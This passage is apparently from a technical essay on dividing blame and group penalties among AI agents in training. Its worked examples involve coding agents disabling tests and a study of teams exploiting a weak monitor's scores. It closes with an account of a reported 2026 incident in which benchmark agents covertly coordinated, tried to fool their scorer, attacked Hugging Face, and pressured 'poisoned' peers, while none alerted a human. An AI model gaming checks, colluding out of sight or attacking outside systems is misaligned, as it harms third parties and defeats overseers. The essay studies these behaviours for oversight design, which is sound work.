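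A simple model makes this exact. Each of *n* agents, with its own weights, disables a test with probability *q*, independently of the others. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if agent *i* does so and 0 if it does not, and let *Y*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ − *q*, which averages zero. The overseer takes *P* points from every agent for each disabled test. If a single number in each agent's weights sets its log-odds of disabling a test, one run changes that number for agent *i* in proportion to

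*g*ᵢ = −*P* (*Y*₁ + … + *Y*ₙ) *Y*ᵢ = −*P* *Y*ᵢ² − *P* *Y*ᵢ × (the sum of the other agents' *Y*s)

The first term comes from the agent's own choice and averages −*Pq*(1 − *q*), so it makes disabling tests less likely. The second comes from the teammates' choices. It averages zero, because their choices are independent of agent *i*'s. The group penalty therefore pushes each agent in the right direction, and by the same average amount as a penalty for its own offenses alone. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. (GRPO's average includes the run itself, which makes the push smaller by a factor of 1 − 1/*G* for *G* runs but does not change its direction.)

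For each teammate, the second term still adds *P*²*q*²(1 − *q*)² to the variance. A larger penalty does not help, because it increases the signal and the noise by the same factor. The table gives the number of team runs needed before the average push on an agent is twice its standard error, if each agent disables a test 10% of the time. It also covers the simpler rule of one penalty per run, however many tests the agents disabled.

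| Agents in the team | Runs needed with a penalty for each offense | Runs needed with one penalty per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 | 31 |
| 20 | 104 | 57 |
| 100 | 424 | about 150,000 |

If the overseer could penalize each agent only for its own offenses, 28 runs would be enough for a team of any size. In a small team, giving a run a single penalty no matter how many offenses it contains reduces noise. But in a team of 100, at least one agent disables a test in almost every run, so nearly every run gets the same penalty. The penalty then cancels out, much as it did when the five agents were compared with one another.

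The second term averages to zero only if the agents' choices are independent. If the coder's careless code makes the tester more likely to disable a test, the penalty gives the coder a useful reason to take more care. The same mechanism does harm when agents' reports help the overseer find more offenses, because training then discourages reporting.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a similar result for tasks with many steps. They compared training on the value of the whole team's actions with training on the value of one agent's action, averaged over what the others might do. Both are unbiased, but the first can have more variance, by at most

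(*n* − 1)(*εB*)² / (1 − *γ*²)

Here *ε* is the most that any one agent's action can change the team's expected reward, *B* limits how strongly the probability of an action responds to the weights, and *γ* is the discount applied to later steps. The bound grows in proportion to the number of teammates and with the square of *ε*. If one careless action can bring a heavy penalty on the team, it can therefore add a great deal of noise to every other agent's training. (Kuba and colleagues also show that counterfactual credit removes the number of agents from the bound.)

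Better algorithms cannot entirely avoid this problem, because a team reward contains too little information. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with a very simple task. Each of *n* agents has two actions, one right and one wrong, and the only feedback is the share of agents that chose correctly. That share can take only *n* + 1 values, so after *m* trials the learner can have seen at most (*n* + 1)ᵐ different sequences of feedback and can have reached at most that many conclusions. If there are too few possible conclusions, some assignment of right actions will defeat the learner. To come close to the best result in every case, it needs at least

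*m* ≥ (0.32*n* − 1.39) / log(*n* + 1)

trials. For 1,000 agents that is about 46. A single penalty for any failure contains even less information, because it has only two possible values. The same argument then gives a minimum of about 460 trials.

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights that learn from the city's overall traffic flow, with one trial a day. They say learning could take on the order of 100,000 days, though their formula gives a minimum of only about 2,800. If each light had its own reward, the number of trials would grow only with the logarithm of the number of lights, because all the lights could learn from every trial. But an agent trained only on its own reward may ignore the harm it does to its neighbors. In a simulated computer network where one machine's failure made its neighbors more likely to fail, agents learned much faster from local rewards,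 but they were not guaranteed to find the best joint behavior.

### Learning to play safe

A heavy group penalty can also lead agents to learn the wrong behavior while they are still exploring (trying out actions to see which ones earn reward). Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, using what later researchers call the penalty game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both get the same reward. In a coding version, each agent could convert its files to format 1 or format 2, or leave them alone. If they choose different formats, the software breaks and both receive *k*, which is zero or negative.

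| | B uses format 1 | B leaves files alone | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **A leaves files alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

The agents do best if they agree on a format, but early in training each acts more or less at random. If B chooses each action a third of the time, format 1 earns A an average of (10 + *k*)/3 points and leaving the files alone earns 2/3 of a point, so leaving the files alone is better on average whenever *k* is below −8. With a penalty of −100, trying a format earns −30 on average, and both agents soon learn to avoid it. After that, neither has a reason to change, because an agent that tries a format while the other leaves its files alone gets 0 instead of 2.

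In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the heavier the penalty, the less often the agents ended up with 10 points. Keeping track of each other's actions made little difference. Making the agents more optimistic, by giving extra weight to the best result an action could have, did help. With a penalty of −10, a strategy that combined this with ordinary exploration always reached the best result in the long run.

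More recent methods have the same difficulty. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) compares four of them on 25 rounds of the penalty game. Without a penalty, all four earned 250 points, the maximum. With penalties from −25 to −100, three earned only 50, or 2 points a round, the reward for leaving the files alone. The fourth, which discards negative advantages, still earned 250. An overseer could not use it to discourage agents from disabling tests, because it would discard that penalty too.

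In the related climbing game, the best reward is 11, but either agent can turn that into 0 or −30 by changing its action. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* reports that the three ordinary methods earned only 6 or 7 points a round. *QSIM* (2026) still uses this game as a test because many algorithms choose a safer result to avoid the −30. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) explains that such results are attractive because a mistake by either agent does little damage.

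The danger is greatest when the overseer penalizes bad outcomes that honest agents can cause by failing to coordinate. A penalty for every broken build could teach coding agents to avoid ambitious changes, because they might clash with a teammate's work. A penalty for disabling tests is safer because an agent can obey that rule whatever its teammates do, although it still adds noise to the innocent agents' rewards.

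The effect of a penalty also depends on when it is introduced. Suppose the agents have already learned to use format 1, so that each agent chooses it 98% of the time and the other actions 1% each. Even with a penalty of −100, format 1 earns an average of 8.8 points, while leaving the files alone earns almost nothing. An overseer could therefore penalize deliberate rule-breaking from the start and add heavy penalties for failed coordination only after the agents have learned to work together.

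### Learning to do nothing

In training, the overseer can avoid the free-riding that Holmstrom described by giving each of the five agents the full team reward, so that an agent whose idleness lowers the reward by 1 point loses the full point itself. Agents can still learn to do little, for at least two reasons. The team may succeed without them, and then their idleness lowers nobody's reward. A heavy penalty may also make useful work too risky. If an edit adds 0.1 points on average before any penalty but has a 2% chance of triggering a 10-point team penalty, it lowers the expected reward by 0.1 points, and training will favor making no edit.

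In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found idle agents in ReMA, a system that solves math problems with two agents. One plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the reasoning. Training gives every turn in the conversation the same signal, based on whether the final answer was right. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written.

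Each agent's influence was measured by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner.

| Version of the system | Score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 |
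| After ReMA training | 74.4 |
| After ReMA training, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| After training with the researchers' own method | 78.4 |

The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 is a difference of three problems and could easily be chance. The change in influence and the blank replies are better evidence of idleness.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's signal by its number of turns. If two runs both succeed with an advantage of +1, each turn gets +0.5 in a run of two turns but only +0.25 in a run of four. Training therefore reinforces the turns of the shorter run more strongly, and runs with an idle agent tended to be shorter. The formula also implies a larger penalty per turn for short runs after a failure. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −0.5 in the short run and −0.25 in the long one. The paper claims the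 opposite, that short runs are penalized less. Under the formula, a group penalty would fall more heavily on each turn of a short run, which might partly counteract the bias toward idleness.

Removing the division reduced the idleness but did not end it. The paper's method also rewards steps that influence what follows, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. Overseers who train agents on a shared reward should therefore check what each one contributes, because the team score can rise even when an agent has stopped working.

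### Help that nobody sees

Agents may also fail to learn a useful behavior when those who benefit cannot see where the benefit came from. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) tested this with two simulated agents in a small grid. Each had a door to open, but there was only one key. An agent earned 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each earned another point if both doors were opened. To earn that extra point, the first agent had to drop the key after using it. Each agent could see only the nine squares around it, so the second could not tell whether the first had left the key for it.

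Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine different methods, and in every case the agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With several methods designed for teams, including COMA, which uses counterfactual credit, the agents almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

Telling each agent its own last action helped. With that information and some memory, agents trained with a plain policy gradient could connect the shared reward with having dropped the key, and they did much better than chance. Their results varied widely, but adding a correction for the way the shared reward changes as the agents learn reduced this variation. COMA and the two other team methods tested with this information still failed.

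The experiment used a bonus for success, but a group penalty for failure would have the same weakness. If both agents lose a point whenever a door stays shut, instead of gaining one when the doors open, each agent's reward is one point lower in every run, and subtracting the average removes that difference. Among coding agents, the equivalent of dropping the key might be restoring a disabled test without telling anyone. Coding agents have an advantage over the simulated ones because the text they work from normally includes their own earlier actions. An overseer should make sure those actions are still included when a long task forces an agent to shorten its context.

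### When the agents share weights

The noise calculations treated each agent as a separate learner, but the five coding agents are instances of one model. Training on any of their runs changes the weights that all later instances will use. If a penalty makes the model less likely to disable tests, it does so for every instance, including those that never disabled one.

"Innocent" therefore describes a run, not a separate learner that training treats unfairly. The coder left the tests alone, but the same weights might have disabled a test if given the tester's instructions and the same failing test. Penalizing the coder's run can still teach the wrong thing, because it makes the model less likely to repeat a good repair.

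Sharing weights can greatly reduce the noise. If all the agents face the same choice, each team run contains *n* examples of it, and the combined push on the weights is

−*P* (*Y*₁ + … + *Y*ₙ)²

With shared weights, a penalty for each offense and a 10% offense rate, a team of five needs about 12 runs instead of 44, and a team of 100 needs about 8 instead of 424. These figures again count the runs needed before the average push is twice its standard error. But if the rule is one penalty per run, a team of 100 still needs about 150,000 runs, because almost all of them get the same penalty. Sharing weights also helps much less if only the tester ever has a chance to disable a test. The other agents' runs then contain no examples of that choice, so penalizing them only adds noise to whatever else the model is learning.

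A uniform penalty also falls on correct actions within the culprit's own run. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token, or piece of text, in a run the same advantage, so one wrong action brings an equal penalty on dozens of correct ones. The survey cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. If each of five agents took that many, a group penalty for one disabled test would discourage about 320 turns, of which perhaps only one was wrong. Identifying the culprit would spare the other four agents' turns, about 256 in total, but the penalty would still discourage about 63 turns in which the culprit did nothing wrong.

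When the agents have separate weights, one model can be innocent of what another did. If the coder and the tester are different models and only the tester ever disables tests, a group penalty cannot teach the coder to stop disabling them, because it never does. The coder can learn something useful from the penalty only if its behavior affects what the tester does.

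## Replacing the uniform penalty with credit for each agent's effect

An overseer can reward each agent for the difference its own action made, holding the other agents' actions fixed. This avoids discouraging much of the innocent agents' good work. The method is called counterfactual credit because the overseer has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Three ways to calculate an agent's effect

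The simplest version is the difference reward. Let *R*(*a*) be the team's reward when the agents take the actions *a*, and let *R*(*a*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) be the reward if agent *i* had taken some default action *c*ᵢ instead and the others had done the same as before. Agent *i* then receives

*D*ᵢ = *R*(*a*) − *R*(*a*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) develops rewards of this kind for large groups of programs. Their earlier *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the actual world with one in which the agent never existed. Agent *i* cannot affect the second term, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the team's reward.

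Difference rewards have two practical drawbacks, according to Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. The overseer usually needs a simulator to find out what the default action would have led to, and it is often unclear what the default should be. Their method, COMA, instead compares the agent's action with the average of everything it might have done:

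*A*ᵢ = *Q*(*a*) − Σ_b πᵢ(*b*) *Q*(*a*₋ᵢ, *b*)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward after the agents take actions *a*, and πᵢ(*b*) is the probability that agent *i* takes action *b*. A critic, a model trained alongside the agents, estimates *Q*. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting the average does not bias training because the average does not depend on which action the agent took. In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than other methods that used a critic.

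The Shapley value, the rule that Friedenberg and Halpern used to divide blame, can be written as a sum over every set *S* of an agent's teammates:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

In this formula, *v*(*S*) is the team's reward if the agents in *S* act as they did and the others take the default action.

Suppose the team of five coding agents loses 10 points for a failure, and the default action is to do nothing wrong. For COMA, suppose also that each agent involved makes its harmful choice 10% of the time. The table gives the penalties for three versions of the failure.

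| Method | One agent disables the test | Two agents disable it, and either would have been enough | One writes a bug, another disables the test, and both were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group penalty | 10 for all five | 10 for all five | 10 for all five |
| Difference reward | 10 | 0 for both | 10 each |
| COMA | 9 | 0 for both | 9 each |
| Shapley value | 10 | 5 each | 5 each |

(Under the last three methods, the agents that did nothing wrong lose nothing.)

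When only one agent is at fault, the difference reward, COMA and the Shapley value all penalize only that agent. COMA's penalty is 9 points because it subtracts the 1-point loss that the agent causes on average in that situation. When two agents each disable the test, undoing one action leaves the test disabled, so the difference reward and COMA penalize neither agent, while the Shapley value splits the penalty between them.

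When the failure required both agents' actions, the difference reward deducts 10 points from each agent, a total of 20 points for 10 points of harm. Each agent's penalty then equals the full harm its own action added, as under Segerson's pollution tax.

The difference reward's failure to blame either of two culprits matters more as misbehavior becomes more common. If any of the five agents can disable the test by itself, the difference reward penalizes an agent for doing so only if none of its four teammates has done it too.

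| Chance that each teammate disables the test | Average penalty for disabling it: difference reward | Average penalty for disabling it: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 2.2 |

If disabling the test gains an agent 1 point, the difference reward deters the agent in a mostly honest team but not in a team where half the agents cheat. The difference reward therefore has the same second equilibrium as a group penalty, in which everyone misbehaves. The Shapley value has no such equilibrium, because each agent loses 2 points even if all five disable the test.

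Calculating Shapley values exactly can take a lot of computation because it requires the team's reward for every possible set of agents, which means 32 sets for five agents and over a million for twenty. Zhang describes a method called SCAR that estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets. With five agents, an overseer could also check each of the ten pairs to see whether undoing both agents' actions would have prevented the failure.

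### Removing an agent and comparing outcomes

COMA scores every action an agent could take. This is practical for a StarCraft unit, which has a short list of actions, but not for a language model, which can write any message. Researchers have had to adapt the idea, and they have not done so often. By July 2026, Zhang had found 56 methods of assigning credit in language-model training, only four of which divided credit among agents.

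Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, remove an agent and run the team without it. In their method, CCPO, agent *i*'s credit is

Δᵢ = *R*(whole team) − *R*(team without *i*)

In one experiment, pairs of agents were trained on math problems. The thinker wrote out some reasoning, and the solver gave the answer. The solver also answered each problem alone, so that the thinker's credit could be worked out by comparison. If the solver did equally well alone, the thinker got no credit, whereas a shared reward would have reinforced whatever the thinker wrote. Removing the solver would have left no answer, so its reward combined the results with and without the thinker.

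CCPO's gains over a shared reward were small and uneven. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with each of four models trained with GRPO. On AMC23, where a single question is worth 2.5 points, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. With a different training method, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, so many of these differences could be chance. CCPO also used more computing than the shared reward, because it needed extra runs and extra checks of the answers.

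Removing an agent also measures the combined effect of everything it did, when an overseer who wants to penalize one action needs the effect of that action alone. Suppose the tester disables a test, which lowers the team's score by 10 points, but also makes repairs that raise it by 12. Without the tester, the team would score 2 points lower, so the tester gets positive credit, and training may reinforce everything it did, including disabling the test. The overseer should replace only the harmful action and keep the rest of the agent's work.

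Li and colleagues also let the agents grade themselves and each other, and the grades determine each agent's share of the credit. That share slightly raises the agent's reward when the team succeeds and slightly lowers it when the team fails. An agent would therefore do best to claim credit for answers it expects to be right and disown the others. On MATH500, this method scored 1.4 points above a shared reward with one model and the same with another.

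### Mixing a team reward with individual grades

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a main agent and its sub-agents to answer questions by searching the web. Their method, M-GRPO, rewards the main agent mostly for a correct final answer. A sub-agent gets nothing if its report is in the wrong format, and otherwise gets

0.1 + 0.4 × (the team's result) + 0.5 × (a grade for its own subtask)

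A language model assigns the grade. If the result and the grade both range from 0 to 1, a sub-agent that does its own job perfectly gets 1 when the team succeeds and 0.6 when it fails. A sub-agent that does its job badly gets 0.5 when the team succeeds and 0.1 when it fails. Good work in a failing team earns slightly more than bad work in a successful one. But the good sub-agent still loses 0.4 points for a failure that was not its fault, so the method keeps a smaller group penalty.

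Hong and colleagues consider this balance crucial. More weight on the team's result would make the training signal noisier, while more weight on the grade would encourage work that earns good grades without helping the team.

Training both kinds of agent gave better results on three web-research benchmarks than training only the main agent or using a single agent. It also used 64 graphics processors, compared with 32 for the single agent. Hong and colleagues did not compare M-GRPO with a plain shared reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the credit.

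### Replaying the run with one message changed

Overseers of agents that communicate in text can often go back to an earlier moment and try something else, which is rarely possible with robots. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) base a method called C3 on this in *The Trace Is the State*. If the log contains everything that influences the agents, the overseer can restore the team to any earlier point, change one message and let the other agents continue from there.

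C3 has an agent write several alternative messages from the same context. For each alternative, the rest of the team finishes the job several times, and the program averages the rewards. An alternative's credit is its average minus the average of the others. Suppose the tester writes four alternatives. One disables the failing test and earns an average of 0 on a set of hidden tests, while the others try to repair the bug and earn 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The message that disables the test gets a credit of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The tester's earlier repairs are the same in all four versions, so they cannot mask the offense, as they could if the overseer measured the tester's effect by removing it from the team.

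Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic that predicts how good each message is. As a reference, they ranked alternative messages by their average reward over 16 fresh continuations. C3's ranking, from four continuations per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The critic's ranking, based on the same training data, had a correlation of 0.29. Even a ranking from a second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73.

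They then trained a planner and a solver on math problems, using C3, a critic-based method called MAPPO, or the shared reward of MAGRPO.

| Method | MATH500 score, short answers | MATH500 score, longer answers | Training tokens, longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 120 million |

(The short-answer scores are averages over five training runs, and the longer-answer scores come from one run each. MAGRPO's 89.0 is from partway through training, which later broke down and left it with a score of 1.9.)

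C3's lead of 8.3 points over MAGRPO almost disappeared when the models could write longer answers. The untrained model already scored 88.5 in that setting, so there was little room for improvement. Part of the lead on short answers may come from learning to finish within the length limit.

C3 used fewer tokens because it reused the part of the run before the change. To get eight complete runs, it generated two plans and four solutions to each plan, for a total of ten messages. Eight separate runs would have taken 16 messages.

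Replaying takes a lot of computation when a team makes many decisions. If five coding agents each take 64 turns, trying four alternatives at every turn with four continuations each means 5,120 partial runs, or about as much work as 2,560 complete ones. But an overseer who knows which message is suspicious needs only 16 partial runs. For example, if the coder's note that a test was obsolete seems to have misled the tester, the overseer could replace the note and see whether the tester still disables the test.

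The results can also be unreliable when a message has little effect. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and compared the two resulting rankings of the first agent's messages. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the real differences between the messages' effects shrank by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the longest chain only restated the problem, so its choice of words hardly mattered. Disabling a test usually matters much more, so it should be easier to detect.

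### Dividing the blame for joint side effects

Warehouse robots can block a narrow corridor when several of them carry large shelves through it at once. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, studied joint side effects like this one. Their method, RECON, divides the joint penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it. Let *R* be the joint penalty, *R*\* the largest penalty possible and *m*ᵢ the smallest penalty robot *i* could have achieved by changing only what it controls. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot *i* pays

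*B*ᵢ = *R* × *b*ᵢ / (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ), where *b*ᵢ = ½ (*R*\* + *R* − *m*ᵢ)

The *R*\* in this formula keeps the blame from becoming negative, but it also assigns part of the penalty to innocent agents. Suppose one of the five coding agents disables a test and the group receives the maximum possible penalty of 10 points. The culprit could have reduced the penalty to zero, so its *b* is 10. The other four could not have reduced it at all, so each has a *b* of 5. The culprit then loses 3.33 points and each innocent agent loses 1.67, so the innocent agents together receive two-thirds of the penalty. If two agents disable the test and neither could have prevented the failure alone, all five lose 2 points each.

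In an experiment by Rustagi and Saisubramanian, two small robots that ignored side effects were in a harmful situation 40% of the time. RECON reduced this to 10%, while a version of the difference reward reduced it only to 39%. The comparison is not a fair test of the two ways of dividing blame, because this version of RECON also used machine learning to predict penalties in new situations, and the difference reward measured each robot against the worst it could have done rather than the best.

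RECON took modestly more computing time than the difference reward. With 100 simulated robots, it took between 4 and 205 minutes on three tasks, compared with between 3 and 174 for the difference reward. But the method needs a model of which combinations cause harm. It also assumes that the robots do not affect one another's tasks, which is not true of coding agents that share a repository.

### Three ways to divide a weak judge's score

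An overseer may have only an unreliable judge. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park's 2026 course project at Stanford University, tested whether the way such a judge's score is divided among the agents affects how much a team learns to exploit the judge.

Three agents worked together on programming problems in a chat that Park told them was private. Each was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its own small set of trainable weights. A weaker model with 3 billion parameters, the monitor, secretly read the whole chat and the finished code and gave a score between 0 and 1. It never saw the tests for the code. Park ran those tests separately to measure how often the code worked, but training used only the monitor's score.

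Park compared three ways of turning that score into a figure for each agent:

- **Shared reward:** every agent gets the team's score.
- **Separate grades:** the monitor grades each agent's contribution.
- **Counterfactual credit:** each agent gets the team's score minus the score the team would have received if that agent had written a different contribution and the others had not changed theirs.

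Park trained each kind of team with GRPO on 200 problems, repeated the training with five random seeds, and tested the trained teams on 50 new problems. The last column of the table shows how much the monitor overpaid, with the standard error.

| Training | Code that passed the tests | Monitor's average score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
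| Three agents, separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Three agents, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The difference in overpayment between counterfactual credit and the other two team rules is too large to be likely by chance. The difference in working code is less certain, because counterfactual credit's 0.60 is only about one and a half standard errors above the shared reward's 0.50.

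The monitor's errors were mostly scores that were too high. It gave failing code at least half marks on 40.5% of the problems, but gave working code less than half marks on only 1.3%. In one case it gave 0.8 to code that failed every test, with a comment praising the team for "discussion and peer review". A team could therefore raise its score by looking organized and careful.

Separate grades did not help because they came from the same monitor, and a contribution that made the team's work look good probably looked good by itself too. The grades also did little to single out a bad contribution. As Park describes the training, each agent's grade multiplies the team's advantage, so a grade between 0 and 1 changes how strongly an agent learns from a run but cannot make training discourage a run that the monitor rated highly.

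Counterfactual credit also depends on the same monitor's scores, but an agent gets credit only if its contribution scores higher than the alternative would have. If every version of its message would have been equally polite and confident, the agent gets no credit for that style. This is a plausible explanation for the result, though Park did not test it directly. An agent that found an unusual way to impress the monitor would still get credit for it.

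Park also looked for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the original model. In the three-agent teams, this changed the monitor's score by at most 0.03, so Park concluded there was little free-riding. A simple classifier using only the words of the chat distinguished high-overpayment runs from low ones 67% to 74% of the time, which suggests that the teams' writing affected the monitor's mistakes.

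The figures don't clearly support Park's claim that the benefit of counterfactual credit grew with training. During the second half of training, overpayment fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 with separate grades, so the difference between the two hardly changed. The share of new problems solved didn't rise under any of the rules in that period.

The experiment used one pair of models, one kind of task, and rewards rather than penalties, and no agent had deliberately broken a rule. Multiplying each agent's credit by the team's advantage could cause a problem with penalties. If an agent lowers the score in a run that is worse than average, both numbers are negative and their product is positive, so training would reinforce what the agent did. An overseer who wants to penalize harmful contributions should use the counterfactual credit itself as the advantage,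 as COMA and C3 do. Counterfactual credit was the slowest of the three rules to train with, because the monitor had to score an extra version of each run for every agent.

### When counterfactual credit fails

More accurate credit can do harm if the overseer doesn't notice the misbehavior. If the reward depends only on whether the active tests pass, the tester raised it from 0 to 1 by disabling the test. The tester's difference reward is therefore +1, while the other four agents get 0, and training will be very efficient at reinforcing the tester's behavior. Counterfactual credit can penalize the agent that caused the failure only after the overseer finds the failure, for example with hidden tests.

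Some actions also cannot be replayed. An overseer can restore a copy of the repository, but it cannot undo an email to a customer and see how the customer would otherwise have behaved. Chen and colleagues require the log to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the results of tool calls and the contents of the agents' memory. If something is truly random, the program can draw it again, which adds noise but no bias. If anything else is missing, their guarantee no longer holds. The overseer could simulate the customer, but the credit would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

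Without replay, a log may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which has a coding equivalent. Suppose the tester skips a slow test exactly when the server is overloaded, the log does not record the server's load, and every run succeeds. Skipping the test might have saved the runs on the overloaded server. Or those runs might have succeeded anyway, and skipping the test at any other time would have caused a failure. The log would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish them.

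Rare failures are hard to detect even with perfect replay. If an agent disables a test once in 10,000 opportunities, only about one in 2,500 sets of four alternative messages will include that choice. The harm may also be rare. If disabling a test harms users 1% of the time, 16 continuations will show no harm in 85% of cases, and the overseer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When the agents already have a rule against disabling tests, penalizing the breach takes much less computation than waiting for its consequences to appear.

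## What AI agents have done when they could help or betray one another

Most of the evidence on shared penalties comes from experiments with people. AI agents have had several chances to help, expose or sabotage one another, in experiments and in one serious accident. None of them faced a group penalty, but these cases give some idea of how much agents care about their own scores and their teammates' scores. A group penalty works only if they care about at least one of the two.

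### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR, about 700 of these later joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

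Many of these agents had a task that they could not do honestly. OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident, says that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. (An agent could have several motives.)

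OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, so an agent gained nothing when another passed. Yet METR found that agents shared their discoveries freely and did not seem to free-ride on one another's work.

Few agents resisted the attack, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. One agent refused because it recognized the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger and ask for access to data. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. These counts are approximate because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and it was often biased in favor of the agent it was reading about.

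### Agents with nothing left to lose

The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had seen its flag before earning it. They called such an agent "poisoned". METR understands that OpenAI never used such a check, so only the agents' belief in it affected their behavior.

Poisoned agents were useful to the others because learning how the scorer worked meant that some agents had to try things that might crash their own runs. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose. One poisoned agent had promised to run an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that there was "NO scoring value loss" and that the result could save hundreds, and the poisoned agent seems to have gone ahead. A second poisoned agent still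 had a very large budget, but it agreed after reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

By contrast, an agent called 49903 removed one of these experiments minutes before submitting its work, though it had invented the experiment and other agents had tried it at their own risk. It did so because it still hoped to pass its own task and estimated that a more ambitious version of the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its run.

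This is what one would expect of agents that weigh their own scores against the good of the group. Suppose that passing is worth 10 points to an agent and that an experiment has a 20% chance of ruining its run. An agent with a 60% chance of passing loses 1.2 points on average by volunteering, so it will refuse unless it values the result at more than 1.2 points. An agent that is sure it has been disqualified loses nothing by volunteering, so it will do so if it has even a slight wish to help.

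Marginal deterrence means keeping a further penalty in reserve, so that an agent already in trouble still has something to lose by doing something worse. The incident at OpenAI suggests that marginal deterrence matters for AI agents too, but it was not an experiment. Recruiters chose the agents with the least to lose, so nobody knows how many of the others would have agreed.

The incident also did not test group penalties, because each agent feared disqualification for what its own transcript contained, and none expected to lose its score for what another agent did.

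Suppose the overseer of the five coding agents can take at most 10 points from each and detects each offense half the time. Disabling a test gains an agent 1 point, and reading forbidden files gains it 3. If the overseer takes all 10 points for either offense, an honest agent that reads the files can expect to lose 5 points, which is enough to deter it. But an agent that has already disabled a test has a 50% chance of losing all 10 points anyway. Reading the files raises that chance to 75%, which adds 2.5 points to its expected loss, less than the 3 it gains, so it will read them. If the overseer instead takes 3 points for disabling a test and 7 for reading the files, the expected losses are 1.5 and 3.5 points, and each offense is unprofitable whether or not the agent has committed the other.

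A group penalty can leave many more agents with nothing to lose. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of committing an offense early in a job, and the overseer detects every offense immediately. If the overseer cancels only the culprit's reward, 1% of agents have nothing to lose for the rest of the job. If it cancels the whole group's reward, 4.9% of agents are in that position for groups of five and 63% for groups of 100, and most of them have done nothing wrong. An overseer could keep the penalty secret until the job ends, but agents may guess that they have lost their scores, and OpenAI's agents guessed wrongly.

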